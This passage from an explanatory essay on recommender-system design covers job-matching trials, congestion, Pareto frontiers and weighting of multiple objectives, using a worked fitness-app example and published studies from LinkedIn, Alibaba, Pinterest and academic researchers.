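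The clearest evidence that recommendations can raise employment comes from Sweden. *How can AI improve search and matching?* (Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot, 2023) reports a trial on Platsbanken, the country's largest online job board. The algorithm used only clicks, recommending to each user vacancies viewed by people who had clicked on similar adverts. The trial ran for a year from April 2021 and covered 1.9 million users. A random share saw a personal list of recommendations when they visited the site, while the others saw the ordinary site.

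Users with recommendations clicked on the recommended vacancies 44% more often and on other vacancies 1% less often. Because the recommended vacancies were a small part of what people looked at, total clicks rose by only 0.4%. Employment in the following six months was about 0.7% higher, significant at the 5% level. These preliminary results show that recommended jobs drew some attention away from other jobs, a substitution that the French experiments could not measure.

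Le Barbanchon and colleagues also found that people with recommendations applied 9% more often for the jobs the system recommended. At the usual success rate, these additional applications would have raised their employment in those jobs by 3.1%. The actual increase was about 2%, mainly because the additional applications were for jobs that were harder for those people to get.

The Swedish system raised employment compared with a website without personal recommendations, although its algorithm predicted clicks, a proxy that leaves out the chance of getting the job. The trial does not show whether an algorithm that predicted hires, or approximated Γ, would have done better. Bied's experiments suggest that such an algorithm might, at least compared with a system that only matches criteria, but none of these trials compared a Γ-based list with no list at all and measured employment in both groups.

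### When many people apply for the same job

Γ does not account for competition between job seekers who receive the same recommendation. This competition can lead to crowding, which economists call *congestion*. Ranking vacancies separately for each person tends to cause congestion, because a vacancy that is promising for one warehouse worker is usually promising for many others.

Suppose three job seekers can each apply for one of three jobs. The table gives the chance that each employer would find each person suitable. Each employer has one post and hires if at least one suitable person applies.

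| | Warehouse | Delivery | Forklift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Bruno | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Chloé | 50% | 30% | 40% |

If the system recommends the best job for each person separately, all three apply to the warehouse. Their chances of being suitable add up to 1.7, but the warehouse can hire only one person. The chance that at least one of them is suitable is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.92, so the expected number of hires is 0.92. If the system instead sends Anne to the delivery job, Bruno to the warehouse and Chloé to the forklift job, the expected number is 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.5.

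Under this arrangement, Anne and Chloé each have a better chance of work than when all three compete for one post, even though each now applies for a job where her individual score is lower. Anne would do better still if she alone could switch to the warehouse while Bruno went elsewhere, so the best arrangement for the group may not be the best for every member.

With hundreds of thousands of people, there are too many possible assignments to check each one. Alfonso Naya and colleagues instead chose everyone's recommendations together using *optimal transport*, a branch of mathematics developed for problems such as moving goods from many mines to many factories at the lowest total cost. The method looks for the assignment with the highest total chance of a hire while spreading job seekers evenly over the vacancies.

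On past data, their hiring algorithm increased congestion, and its performance fell sharply once they allowed for competition between people who received the same recommendation. With optimal transport, hiring chances looked lower when competition was ignored, as Anne's and Chloé's do in the example, but were better across the whole range when it was included. The calculation could not show whether people would have followed the new recommendations.

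Behaghel's team also designed their emails to avoid sending too many people to the most promising firms, because in their model a firm's hiring rises less than proportionally as more people apply. They also weighed a firm's prospects against the difficulty of changing occupation. To test for congestion, they randomly assigned some firms to be recommended to an average of 41 people and others to an average of 85. Applications succeeded 0.77% of the time at the first group of firms and 0.66% at the second (*p* = 0.09).

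The success rate fell, as the theory predicts, but the size of the fall is hard to believe. The additional recommendations increased the number of applications to a firm by only about 4%, while the success rate fell by 13%. Taken literally, these figures mean that firms hired fewer people because more applied. Chance probably accounts for much of the difference, and Behaghel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine from their data how strong congestion is.

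The Swedish trial had a better test of congestion because it randomized which vacancies could be recommended as well as which people received recommendations. People without recommendations fared about 1.5% worse when they applied for recommended jobs, but congestion reduced the overall 2% gain in employment on those jobs by only about 0.05 of a percentage point. The researchers also kept some local job markets out of the trial and found no sign of large losses among firms whose vacancies were not recommended. Recommendations of less popular vacancies had larger effects, so it may help to favour jobs that fewer people have noticed.

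Congestion matters more as more people follow the recommendations. At the combined algorithm's rate of 6 applications per 1,000 recommendations, a vacancy recommended to 500 people receives about three additional applications. If one in five applied, it would receive 100. Hiring chances estimated when few people followed the algorithm's advice would then be far too high, and the employment service would have to estimate them again.

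## Finding the available trade-offs

Before weighing adoption against value, a designer needs to know which combinations of the two are available. Of the fitness app's five plans, C dominates D, which leaves A, E, B and C on the Pareto frontier.

For a longer list, she can sort the options by adoption rate, highest first, and keep each one whose value is higher than every value above it. Sorted this way, the five plans are C, D, B, E and A, with values of 3, 2, 7, 8 and 10 points, so she drops only plan D.

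The frontier depends on which quantities she compares. Suppose she replaces the value per follower with the average gain across everyone who sees the plan, and people who decline gain nothing. Plan B then adds 2.1 points with 30% adoption, which beats plan A (1.0 points, 10%) and plan E (1.6 points, 20%) on both measures. Only B and C remain on the frontier. The list is shorter because the average gain is value multiplied by adoption, so it already includes part of the trade-off.

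A measured frontier also covers only the options that somebody has tried. If the app's trainers devise a plan F that 30% of users keep to, with a value of 8.5 points, it dominates both B and E, and the designer no longer has to choose between them. A better model can have the same effect. If it can identify the few people who would keep to plan A, the app can show them that plan and show everyone else an easier one.

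In *Multiobjective Hyperparameter Optimization of Recommender Systems*, Moscati, Deldjoo and colleagues tested many settings of four recommendation algorithms on data about films, music and household goods. They call a setting Pareto-optimal only "on the considered set", meaning relative to the other settings they tested. In eight of the twelve combinations of algorithm and dataset, the more accurate of the Pareto-optimal settings tended to do worse on at least one other quality, such as novelty or fairness. The other four showed no such conflict. The direction and steepness of the trade-off varied with both the algorithm and the data, so a designer cannot safely assume that another company's trade-offs apply to their own system.

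### Weighted sums and their blind spot

Many recommenders combine their objectives in a weighted sum. The app's designer might score each plan as

score = value if adopted + *w* × adoption rate

with the adoption rate as a fraction. The weight *w* works like a price. At *w* = 15, she would give up 1.5 points of value to gain ten more followers per 100 users.

| Plan | Score at *w* = 10 | Score at *w* = 17 | Score at *w* = 25 |
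|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.0 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| E | 10.0 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| B | 10.0 | 12.1 | 14.5 |
| C | 8.0 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| D | 6.5 | 9.65 | 13.25 |

Plan A is best when the weight *w* is below 15, plan B when it is between 15 and 20, and plan C when it is above 20. Raising *w* from 16 to 19 therefore doesn't change the choice, but raising it from 19 to 21 replaces plan B with plan C, whose followers gain 4 points less.

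Plan E is not the best plan at any weight, because it beats plan A only if *w* is above 20 and plan B only if *w* is below 10. On a graph of value against adoption, the straight line joining A and B passes through 8.5 points at 20% adoption, and plan E lies just under it, at 8. If plan E were worth 8.6 points, it would be the best plan for weights between 14 and 16.

*Toward Pareto Efficient Fairness-Utility Trade-off in Recommendation through Reinforcement Learning* (Ge, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *convex coverage set* for a set of undominated options that includes a best option for every choice of weights. Here the set consists of A, B and C. A designer who looked for trade-offs only by varying *w* would never find plan E, although it is the best plan for users who would gain between 5 and 6 points unaided.

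The blind spot is harmless when both objectives are averages over everyone who sees a suggestion, because a designer can then mix two options found by weighting. Showing one option to half the users and the other to the rest gives a result halfway between them. The value per follower does not average in this way. Suppose the app shows plan A to 500 users and plan B to another 500. It gets 50 followers who gain 10 points and 150 who gain 7, which is an average gain of 7.75 across 200 followers. Showing plan E to all 1,000 users also gets 200 followers, but they gain 8 points each.

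### Floors and filters

A designer can find plan E by setting a minimum level, or floor, for one objective and choosing the qualifying plan that does best on the other. With a floor of 20% on adoption, plans E, B, C and D qualify, and E has the highest value. Raising the floor gradually from zero selects A, E, B and C in turn, so this method can reach every plan on the frontier.

A floor on adoption is easy to explain to colleagues, but a small error in the estimated adoption rate can change which plan is chosen. Plan E only just qualifies. If its true adoption rate is 19%, the rule selects plan B instead, and each follower does one point worse.

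Companies often know their minimum requirements better than they know how much weight to give each objective. *Constrained Optimization for Homepage Relevance* (Agarwal, Chatterjee and colleagues) describes how LinkedIn chose promotional boxes for its homepage, such as invitations to join a group or endorse a friend's skills. LinkedIn looked for the choice that produced the most engagement while meeting certain business constraints.

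A related method, filter-then-rank, keeps the best options on one objective and sorts them by the other. If the designer keeps the two plans with the highest value, A and E, and picks the more popular one, she gets plan E. If she keeps three, she gets plan B. The French researchers made their mixtures of two job rankings this way. However, the designer cannot tell from ranks alone how much she is giving up, because the tenth-best plan may be almost as good as the best or much worse.

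LinkedIn used a version of filter-then-rank in TalentMatch, a product that sold employers a list of the 24 best candidates for an advertised job. A candidate whose skills fit the job perfectly is of little use to an employer if she is happy in her current job and ignores the message. *(A Few) Key Lessons Learned Building Recommender Systems For Large-scale Social Networks*, a 2012 LinkedIn talk, describes how the system first took more candidates than it needed, ranked by how well they matched the job. It then reordered them to favour people likely to reply, and measured how far the new list had moved from the original.

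LinkedIn used job-seeking as a proxy for willingness to reply, because job seekers were 16 times as likely as other members to answer hiring managers. A separate model used signs such as job searches and the number of colleagues who had recently left to estimate each member's chance of changing jobs in the next month. If, for example, 32% of job seekers and 2% of other members reply, a list with 6 job seekers and 18 others gets 2.3 replies on average, while a list with 12 of each gets 4.1. The second list is better for the employer unless the six additional job seekers are much less suitable than the members they replace.

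Rodriguez, Posse and Zhang presented the method at a conference that year. Their abstract, in ACM RecSys' *Multi-Objective Recommendation and Human Factors*, reports a significant improvement in the system's usefulness, with an "acceptable and predictable" loss in match quality. Predictability was one of their requirements because they wanted to know how much each adjustment would reduce match quality. Whether a loss is acceptable is a business judgement, which the company checked partly by tracking how often employers bought the lists and emailed the candidates.

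### Training one model for many weights

Adjusting a finished ranking is quick, but the model behind it is still optimized for its original objective. Engineers can instead train a model on several objectives at once. Because priorities change, they then need either a good way to set the weight of each objective or a model that works with many different weights. *Enhancing E-Commerce Recommender System Adaptability with Online Deep Controllable Learning-to-Rank* describes how the main objective of an online shop's recommender typically changes around a sale. Before the sale it is the rate at which customers add items to their baskets, during the sale the value of goods sold, and immediately afterwards clicks.

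Researchers at Alibaba worked on the conflict between clicks and sales. The items that attract the most clicks don't always bring in the most money, so a ranking that is best for one can be poor for the other. Sales were the company's main objective, but the researchers expected that too few clicks would eventually reduce the number of daily visitors.

*A pareto-efficient algorithm for multiple objective optimization in e-commerce recommendation* (2019) describes a method that adjusts the objectives' weights during training instead of having engineers choose them. At each step, one small change to the model would most improve the click objective, and another would most improve the sales objective. The algorithm looks for the weights that bring the two weighted changes closest to cancelling out. Once they cancel completely, no small change would improve both objectives. To find other points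 on the frontier, engineers set different minimum weights and train again.

The researchers report that the method outperformed existing ones in tests on past data and on the live site. But the mathematical condition applies only to small changes, so a very different model could still dominate the result. Each point on the frontier also takes another round of training.

Ge and colleagues avoid the repeated training by giving the model the weights as an input, alongside each user's data. During training they vary the weights and use each example with both the current weights and some earlier ones, so that the model keeps working for both. After one training run, a manager can enter any weights and get the corresponding recommendations. The researchers used the method to balance clicks against fair exposure for less popular items. It still relies on weighted sums, so it would miss an option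 like plan E.

More recent systems vary the weights from one user or request to another. Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, combines predicted outcomes in a final ranking stage, and *Pantheon* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a personalised version. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that Alibaba researchers published a similar system in August 2026. It learns which weights raise sales over four days and uses this to set the weights for each search. In a 41-day test, sales value and clicks each rose by 0.36% and purchases by 0.12%. If all three of these small gains are real, Alibaba moved the frontier outward rather than merely trading clicks for sales.

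### Pinterest's sweep

Pinterest is a site where people save images, called Pins, to themed boards. Its home feed ranks about 2,000 candidate Pins for each request by a weighted sum of predicted responses, according to *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026).

Two predictions make up almost 90% of the total score. One is for saves, and the other is for what this section calls related views, which occur when a user sees a Pin among others related to it. Pinterest gave saves a weight of 91.6 and related views a weight of 9.1, but the predictions are on different scales, so saves do not necessarily matter ten times as much. Raising the weight on related views from 1 to 30 increases their share of the total from under 1% to nearly half. Engineers used to choose such weights through repeated experiments, which often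 took weeks or months, and then apply the same weights to everyone.

Zhou's team allowed seven values for each weight, which gives 49 pairs. For 1.25% of requests, the system picked a pair at random and recorded whether the user then saved anything and whether any related views followed. The researchers used 14 days of these records to train a second model. For each request and each pair of weights, it predicts *s*, the chance of at least one save, and *r*, the chance of at least one related view. The system then uses the pair with the highest value of

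α × *r* + (1 − α) × *s*

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two objectives. Suppose one pair gives a user a 10% chance of a save and a 30% chance of a related view, while another gives 8% and 36%. The system picks the first pair if α is below 0.25 and the second if it is above. With the same α, the system may pick a different pair for another user.

Engineers can change α without retraining anything. Zhou and colleagues tried 25 values on another seven days of random records and discarded the dominated ones. To estimate the results for a given α, they kept only the requests where the randomly chosen pair matched the pair that α would have selected. Because the matches occurred by chance, these requests are a fair sample of all requests.

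They then tested three values on live users for two weeks, each on 1% of the home feed's traffic. The table compares the predicted and actual changes from Pinterest's existing weights.

| α | Saves, predicted | Saves, actual | Related views, predicted | Related views, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% |
| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% |
| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% |

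The predictions ranked the three settings correctly on both objectives. The paper reports correlations of 0.999 and 0.986 between prediction and result, but with only three points these add little to the correct ranking. The predicted effect sizes were less reliable. At α = 0.24, related views rose by only a quarter of the predicted amount, and the number of sessions with at least one key positive action rose by 0.13%.

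To test whether the gains came from tailoring the weights to each request, the researchers also gave everyone the average of the system's chosen weights. With this average, saves fell by 0.24% and related views rose by 0.07%, whereas with tailored weights saves rose by 0.12% and related views by 0.21%. Tailoring therefore seems to have slightly improved the frontier itself. The experiment shows one way to map a trade-off, but because both objectives are forms of engagement, it does not show whether users benefited.

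The room for improvement varied widely between users. *Core* users had saved something on at least 4 of the previous 28 days. *Casual* users had visited on at least 4 of those days but saved less often. When the researchers chose a separate α for each group, emphasizing saves, casual users saved 7.62% more and their related views rose by 0.10%. Core users' saves and related views both fell slightly. In the offline estimates, only one value of α improved both objectives for core users, perhaps because the old weights already suited them.

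Casual users had the most room for improvement, but their large gain had little effect on total saves, which rose by 0.65%. This is because core users make roughly four-fifths of all saves, judging by Pinterest's figures.

### How logged data can mislead

Most companies have far more data on some suggestions than on others. Suppose the fitness app has shown plan B to 4,000 users but plan E to only 40. If 20% of people would keep to plan E, the designer should expect eight of the 40 to do so. But there is about a 9% chance that twelve or more will, which would put the measured rate at 30% or higher. Plan E would then appear to dominate plan B, and the designer would wrongly drop plan B.

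More records will not remove selection bias. If the app showed plan E only to gym members, their adoption rate may be far higher than other users' would be. A model trained on these records can only extrapolate to other users, and its predictions for them may look as precise as those for plan B.

Pinterest avoided this problem by choosing weights at random for some requests. However, this gives a few users an odd feed, and most of the records are useless for judging any one policy. With 49 equally likely pairs of weights, only about 20,000 of a million random requests would use the pair that a given policy would have chosen.

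Chance also makes some settings look better than they are, and this gets worse as a designer tries more settings. Suppose she tests 25 versions of plan B that differ only in screen colour, and all have a true adoption rate of 30% and a true value of 7 points. If the measurement errors are independent, about four versions will look undominated on average. If each measured adoption rate has a standard error of 2 percentage points, the highest will probably be around 34%. A frontier drawn through the best-looking results will therefore show better trade-offs than any version really offers.

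Pinterest's core users may be an example. The researchers picked the only value of α that seemed to improve both objectives for this group. The predicted rise in related views was 0.75%, but related views fell in the live tests.

The designer can choose the undominated settings on one data set and measure them again on another, as Moscati and colleagues did. Settings that were undominated only by chance will usually do worse the second time. Measuring again cannot correct a bias that both data sets share, so the designer still needs to try the settings on users.

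### Checking the frontier online

In an online test, the designer picks a few points from different parts of the frontier, assigns users at random to one of them or to the current system, and compares the actual changes with the predicted ones, including whether each objective rose or fell. Predicted and actual changes can be highly correlated even when some predictions have the wrong sign. Among Pinterest's least active users, the predicted changes in saves under three policies were +4.87%, +3.12% and +0.70%, and the actual changes were +1.70%, −1.42% and −2.44%. The correlation is 0.93, but the second and third policies reduced saves instead of increasing them.

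Testing the same policy more than once also helps. Pinterest effectively did this, because core users had the same α in all three tests. Their saves changed by −0.09%, +0.36% and −0.11%, which suggests that differences of up to about half a percentage point in this group may be noise. Their related views fell every time, by 0.20% to 0.33%. This looks more like a real effect, although all three tests used the same baseline group, so anything unusual about that group would have distorted every comparison.

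The test must last long enough for the novelty to wear off. LinkedIn found that new job recommendation algorithms appeared twice as effective in their first week as they later proved to be. Jannach notes that companies' online tests last from a few weeks to several months. The fitness app's test would need to last at least twelve weeks, because its measure of adoption takes that long.

Adoption is much easier to check than value. By the same statistical standard as before, the designer needs about 290 users in each group to detect the difference between plan E's adoption rate of 20% and plan B's 30%. She would need roughly 30,000 in each of three groups (plan E, plan B and no plan) to detect the one-point difference in value, if individual scores have a standard deviation of 10. Few apps could run a test that large. Until she has better evidence on value, she should keep both plans on the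 list, even if one appears to dominate the other by a fraction of a point.

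## Choosing one point on the frontier

Plans A, E, B and C are all on the fitness app's frontier, and the comparison that ruled out plan D cannot rank them. To choose between them, the designer has to assume something about how much an additional follower matters compared with a larger gain for each follower. Every selection rule contains such an assumption, although it may be hard to spot. Paparella, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation*, found no agreed rule among search and recommendation researchers. Many papers trace a frontier without explaining how the researchers picked a point on it.

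### Rules that start from a goal

If adoption matters only as a means to fitness, the designer should pick the plan with the highest expected outcome. With a fallback of zero, this is plan B, at 2.1 points per user. The rule requires a good estimate of the fallback, and it does not favor plans that spread the same total gain over more people.

The designer may also value adoption for its later effects. Suppose her real goal is fitness after a year, and people who keep to any plan for twelve weeks form a habit that adds another *x* points by then. Each plan is then worth its average gain plus *x* times its adoption rate. Plan B is best if *x* is below 3 and plan C if it is above. At *x* = 4, for example, plan B is worth 2.1 + 1.2 = 3.3 points per user and plan C is worth 1.5 + 2.0 = 3.5.

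Here *x* is an exchange rate between followers and points, and the designer can estimate it by tracking the users in her trial for a year. This is better than choosing a weight by instinct, but the estimate depends on the long-term goal. If she derived the rate from subscription renewals instead, it would measure what a follower is worth to the company.

With a floor of 20% on adoption, the designer picks plan E. This rule assumes that 19% adoption is unacceptable and that followers beyond 20% are worth nothing. The second assumption is hard to defend here, because plan B would help ten more people in every hundred while reducing the gain for each of the others by one point. Floors make more sense when a real threshold exists. If doctors thought a gain of less than 5 points had no effect on health, the designer could set a floor of 5 on value and choose the most popular plan that meets it,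 which is plan B.

### Distance from an ideal point

Another common rule is to choose the plan closest to the *utopia point*, an imaginary option that matches the best plan on each objective. For the exercise plans, the utopia point combines plan C's 50% adoption with plan A's 10 points. The table shows each plan's straight-line distance from it on three scales.

| Plan | Adoption as a fraction (0.1 to 0.5) | Adoption as a percentage (10 to 50) | Both axes rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
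|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 40.0 | 1.00 |
| E | 2.02 | 30.1 | 0.80 |
| B | 3.01 | 20.2 | 0.66 |
| C | 7.00 | 7.0 | 1.00 |
| Closest | A | C | B |

The choice should not depend on whether 10% is written as 0.1 or as 10, but switching between them moves it from one end of the frontier to the other. Rescaling both axes fixes this problem and selects plan B. However, it also assumes that going from the lowest adoption rate to the highest matters exactly as much as going from the lowest value to the highest. Ten percentage points of adoption then count as much as 1.75 points of fitness. Nobody chose that exchange rate, and it would change if the trainers tested a more extreme plan. Plan B is still a fairly safe choice, because it stays closest as long as ten percentage points count for between 1 and about 3.2 points of fitness.

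The same problem can occur with real systems. Paparella and colleagues compared models that rank web pages, using accuracy and the time taken per document. They measured time in seconds without rescaling it. Even the slowest model took less than 0.00002 seconds, so every model was almost perfect on speed, and the distance rule picked the most accurate one. That model took about eight times as long as the fastest one on their shortlist and raised the accuracy score from 0.518 to 0.523.

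Some rules are meant to work without an ideal point. One looks for a *knee*, a point where moving in either direction loses a lot on one objective and gains little on the other. Plan B is a knee because switching to plan C loses 2 points of value for every ten percentage points of adoption gained, while switching to plan E gains only 1 point of value for every ten percentage points of adoption lost. A related method draws many random weights and picks the option that is best most often. On the rescaled axes, plan C would be best for 46.7% of weights, plan A for 46.2% and plan B for the remaining 7%. A designer who ran this method twice could easily get plan A once and plan C once. Paparella and colleagues criticise the method for this kind of inconsistency.

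The *hypervolume* rule measures the area of the rectangle between an option and a reference point, which usually represents the worst possible result. If the reference point is zero adoption and zero value, a plan's area is its adoption rate times its value, which is again the expected outcome. For the exercise plans, the reference value acts as the assumed fallback, or how well people do without help. Raising it from 0 to 5.5 changes the choice from plan B to plan E. Paparella and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen reference point can distort the results.

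### Results for individual users

These rules use averages, which hide how results vary between users. Paparella and colleagues propose Population Distance from Utopia, which measures how far each user's result is from the ideal, squares the distances and adds them up. The designer picks the option with the lowest total. (The published formula takes the logarithm of the total, which does not affect the ranking.) Squaring makes one large shortfall count for more than several small ones that add up to the same distance.

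Suppose the ideal is for every user to gain 10 points. Half of plan C's users fall 7 points short and the other half fall 10 short, so the average squared shortfall is 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 100 = 74.5. Plan B's is 72.7, plan E's is 80.8 and plan A's is 90. Plan B is still the best, but plan C is now a close second. It ranks above plan E despite a lower average gain because fewer of its users gain nothing.

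The designer can also set a different ideal for each user, which the paper calls *calibration*. If everybody were content with 4 points and a larger gain brought no further benefit, plan C would win easily, with 8.5 against plan B's 11.2.

Paparella and colleagues tested the method on 48 settings of a recommendation algorithm, using data on Goodreads readers and Amazon Music customers. They measured both *recall*, the share of each person's chosen items that the algorithm recommended, and the share of recommendations that were less popular items. To calibrate the method, they estimated from each person's history how much that person liked popular items.

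| Selection rule | Goodreads: recall | Goodreads: less popular items | Amazon Music: recall | Amazon Music: less popular items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of the averages | 5.0% | 3.6% | 8.5% | 13.1% |
| User by user, one ideal for all | 4.3% | 4.4% | 6.3% | 19.8% |
| User by user, individual ideals | 8.2% | 1.1% | 6.3% | 19.8% |

On Goodreads, where people had more mainstream tastes, individual ideals almost doubled recall but cut the share of less popular books to a quarter. The paper interprets this as a better match to readers' tastes. That is doubtful, because the average reader's ideal share of less popular books was still 65%, and the chosen setting was further from it than the alternatives were. Lowering the ideal share reduced the penalty for missing it, so recall probably decided the outcome. The chosen setting was also almost tied with the one chosen using a single ideal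 for all, with a total squared distance only about 1% lower.

Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier*, object that the utopia point may be unattainable. For example, a list of ten films cannot be entirely relevant to someone who likes only six of the films available. They instead compute the Pareto frontier, the set of best achievable combinations of relevance and fairness, from records of what people chose. Fairness here means that all items appear about equally often. The evaluator picks a target point on the frontier, for instance halfway along it, and ranks systems by their distance from that point.

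In one of their examples, a system scores 0.2 for relevance and 0.9 for fairness, and another scores 0.5 for both. The first has the higher average, but the second is closer to the halfway target. In tests on six datasets, the two methods disagreed about the best system in 29% of comparisons. Choosing the halfway target is still a value judgement, but the evaluator has to state it. A follow-up, *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026), notes that some researchers show only that their system dominates its rivals, which does not reveal how far the system is from the best achievable result.

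*PreferRec* (2026) chooses a separate list for each user. It generates many candidate lists, estimates which mix of accuracy, diversity and novelty suits the user, and shows the list whose scores best match that mix. It measures the match by the angle between the two sets of scores, so scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 match 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 perfectly. The method therefore relies on an earlier step to remove lists that have the right proportions but score poorly on all three.

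### Weights for noisy predictions

In a weighted sum of predicted actions, some actions are better evidence of value than others. The fitness app could predict whether a user will finish the first week of a plan and whether she will finish all twelve. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) works out how much weight each prediction should get.

They call an action *value-faithful* if people are much more likely to take it on an item they would value on reflection than on a worse one. It might seem best to give the most faithful action the most weight, but it may also be rare and therefore hard to predict. If the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, the best weight for each action is proportional to

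value-faithfulness ÷ variance of the prediction error

Suppose users are 40 percentage points more likely to last twelve weeks on the better of two plans, and 20 points more likely to finish the first week. The app has few complete twelve-week records, so the error variance is 0.08 for the twelve-week prediction and 0.02 for the first-week one. Dividing each difference by its error variance gives 0.4 / 0.08 = 5 for twelve weeks and 0.2 / 0.02 = 10 for the first week. First-week completion should therefore get twice the weight, even though the better plan raises it by only half as much.

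With these weights, the app ranks the better plan first 92% of the time. Weights based on faithfulness alone would achieve 89%, and the twelve-week prediction by itself 84%. As the app collects more twelve-week records, the best weights will shift towards that prediction.

Milli and colleagues also consider the people who produce the items, such as publishers who write headlines to attract clicks. In their model, two producers compete for the top place and can spend effort on getting users to act without improving what they offer. Both end up spending the same effort, so the ranking does not change and users are no worse off, but the producers have wasted their effort. Giving more weight to actions that are hard to manipulate would reduce this waste.

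The best weights for users can therefore differ from the best weights for producers, and a platform has to decide whose interests come first. The conclusion that manipulation leaves users unharmed is weaker, because it depends on the model's assumptions that both producers find manipulation equally easy and that a misleading headline does not itself annoy anyone.

Milli and colleagues applied the formula to a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook. In 2017 Facebook gave each emoji reaction, including "angry", five times the weight of a like. The researchers assumed that a "love" reaction showed real value and judged the other reactions by how closely they correlated with it. They estimated weights from one month's data, used them to rank the next month's most viewed links, and repeated this through the year. Their weights favoured "love" and "wow". The links they ranked highest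 had more value by this definition, less misinformation and better-quality sources than the links ranked highest by Facebook's weights or by weights that ignored noise.

The gain in value depends on a debatable assumption about "love". The results for misinformation and source quality are more persuasive because the researchers did not use either measure to set the weights. However, the rankings were only calculated from past data, so nobody knows how users or publishers would have reacted to them.

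### What people prefer when the totals are equal

Designers could also ask people which kind of advice they would choose. In an experiment by Dove and colleagues, most people preferred goal-directed advice, which was more effective, to adoption-directed advice, which was more popular.

Suppose 1,000 drivers use the app in the flight scenario. With the long detour, 150 follow the advice and 135 of them catch their plane (90%). With the direct road, 900 follow the advice and 135 catch their plane (15%). Of the drivers who ignore the advice, 1% succeed on their own, which brings the totals to about 144 for the detour and 136 for the direct road. In the milder version, with 60% and 45%, the totals differ by fewer than two drivers. Someone who cared only about the number of successes would have little reason to prefer either route.

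The two screens differ much more in who misses their plane. Only 15 drivers follow the advice and still miss it with the detour, compared with 765 with the direct road. People who prefer the detour may feel that an app is responsible for drivers who follow its advice but not for those who ignore it. Some participants gave this explanation, including one who wrote that an app "can't control who chooses to follow their advice" but can control the quality of that advice.

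The researchers recruited 1,589 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave each person one scenario and one of three roles. The table breaks down the overall figure of 80.5%, which covers the 817 people whose answers they kept.

| Group | Share choosing goal-directed advice |
|---|---|
| Catching a flight | 89.6% |
| Investing for retirement | 80.6% |
| Healthier living | 74.5% |
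| Training for a 5-kilometre run | 74.5% |
| Asked what they would show as the developer | 78.3% |
| Asked what they would want to see as the user | 80.3% |
| Asked which advice was more ethical | 83.0% |

The differences between roles were not statistically significant, but the flight scenario differed significantly from the other three. A driver either catches the plane or misses it, while someone who follows half of a health plan may still benefit. Participants who chose adoption-directed advice for health or investing often mentioned partial progress or the benefit to more people, but nobody mentioned the benefit to more people in the flight scenario.

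There are possible explanations other than a view about responsibility. Participants in the role of the user may have assumed that they would follow the advice, in which case a 90% chance is obviously better than 15%. Several wrote that they were determined people and did not care what others did. The size of the gap between the options also made no detectable difference, although followers gained much less in the milder version. Many people may have picked the advice that sounded better without weighing the figures.

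The researchers excluded 434 people who failed an attention check and 444 who wrongly thought that the chance of success determined how many users would follow the advice. (These numbers add up to more than the total excluded, so some people were probably in both groups.) Among the 444, only 65.9% chose goal-directed advice, and for the run the share was 54%. Pooling them with the 817 gives about 75%, still a majority. But the participants were American online workers making a single hypothetical decision, and Dove and colleagues suggest that people in less individualistic societies might answer differently.

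### Whom the advice should serve

One possible view is that an app should offer its best advice and so give the most help to the users who will follow it. A user who asks how to get fit deserves a good answer, and other people's reluctance is a poor reason to give her a weaker one. She may also assume that a recommended plan is the most effective one. If the app shows her plan C because most users dislike hard exercise, it misleads her unless it tells her why.

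However, the designer knows in advance that nine in ten users will not keep to plan A. Some could if they tried harder, but others work night shifts, care for children or have bad knees. If only people who are already fit and have free time can follow a plan, it will mostly help those who need it least. The argument from responsibility is much stronger for a driver who ignores a detour than for a nurse who cannot exercise every day.

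A designer might instead try to help as many people as possible. Plan C helps 500 of every 1,000 users, while plan A helps 100. Even a small improvement may matter a great deal to someone who was doing nothing. But counting people ignores how much each person gains. Plan C helps 200 more people than plan B but produces 600 fewer points in total. A suggestion to stand up once a day might help 900 people by a tenth of a point each, and would rank above plan C by this standard. A better version of the argument gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. This could justify choosing plan C over plan B if the additional followers were the least fit users, which the designer can check in her data.

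The app could also show several plans, with accurate figures for each, and let users choose. Users know about their own knees and working hours, and they wouldn't have to settle for a plan designed for the average user. Suppose everyone who could keep to a harder plan could also keep to any easier one, and all users chose the hardest plan they could manage. Then 10% would follow plan A, 10% plan E, 10% plan B and 20% plan C. The average gain would be 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 3.1 points, nearly 50% more than from showing everyone plan B.

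People may overestimate their determination, however. Suppose those who could keep to plan A choose it, but some of the others also choose it, give up and gain nothing. The menu then beats plan B only if at least 52% of the people who could manage one of the easier plans choose correctly (1.0 + 0.52 × 2.1 ≈ 2.1). Dove and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to exaggerate their abilities, so the designer should test the menu before relying on it.

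There is some evidence that informing people works at least as well as steering them. In *For the ‘Greater Good’*, Dasgupta, Fiala and Mol (2024) ran an online experiment with 2,600 people in groups of four. Each person chose between two options, both with room for two people, without knowing exactly how much one option would pay. Some participants received a recommendation calculated to maximise their group's total payoff, while others learned their own exact payoffs.

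About 71.5% of people followed the recommendation, but only 38% did so when it was against their own interest, and many of them had misunderstood the game. The recommendations did not raise the groups' total payoffs above what full information achieved. People in the experiment competed for limited places, which they don't do when choosing an exercise plan, so it offers only indirect support for a menu. But it suggests that a designer who quietly recommends what is best for the group overall should not count on people to comply.

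A menu also leaves part of the original problem unsolved, because the designer still has to decide which plan to put first, and many users will probably take that one. Dove and colleagues point out that a navigation app can show several routes side by side but still has to choose which one to suggest first.

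## Advice in sequence, and when to give none

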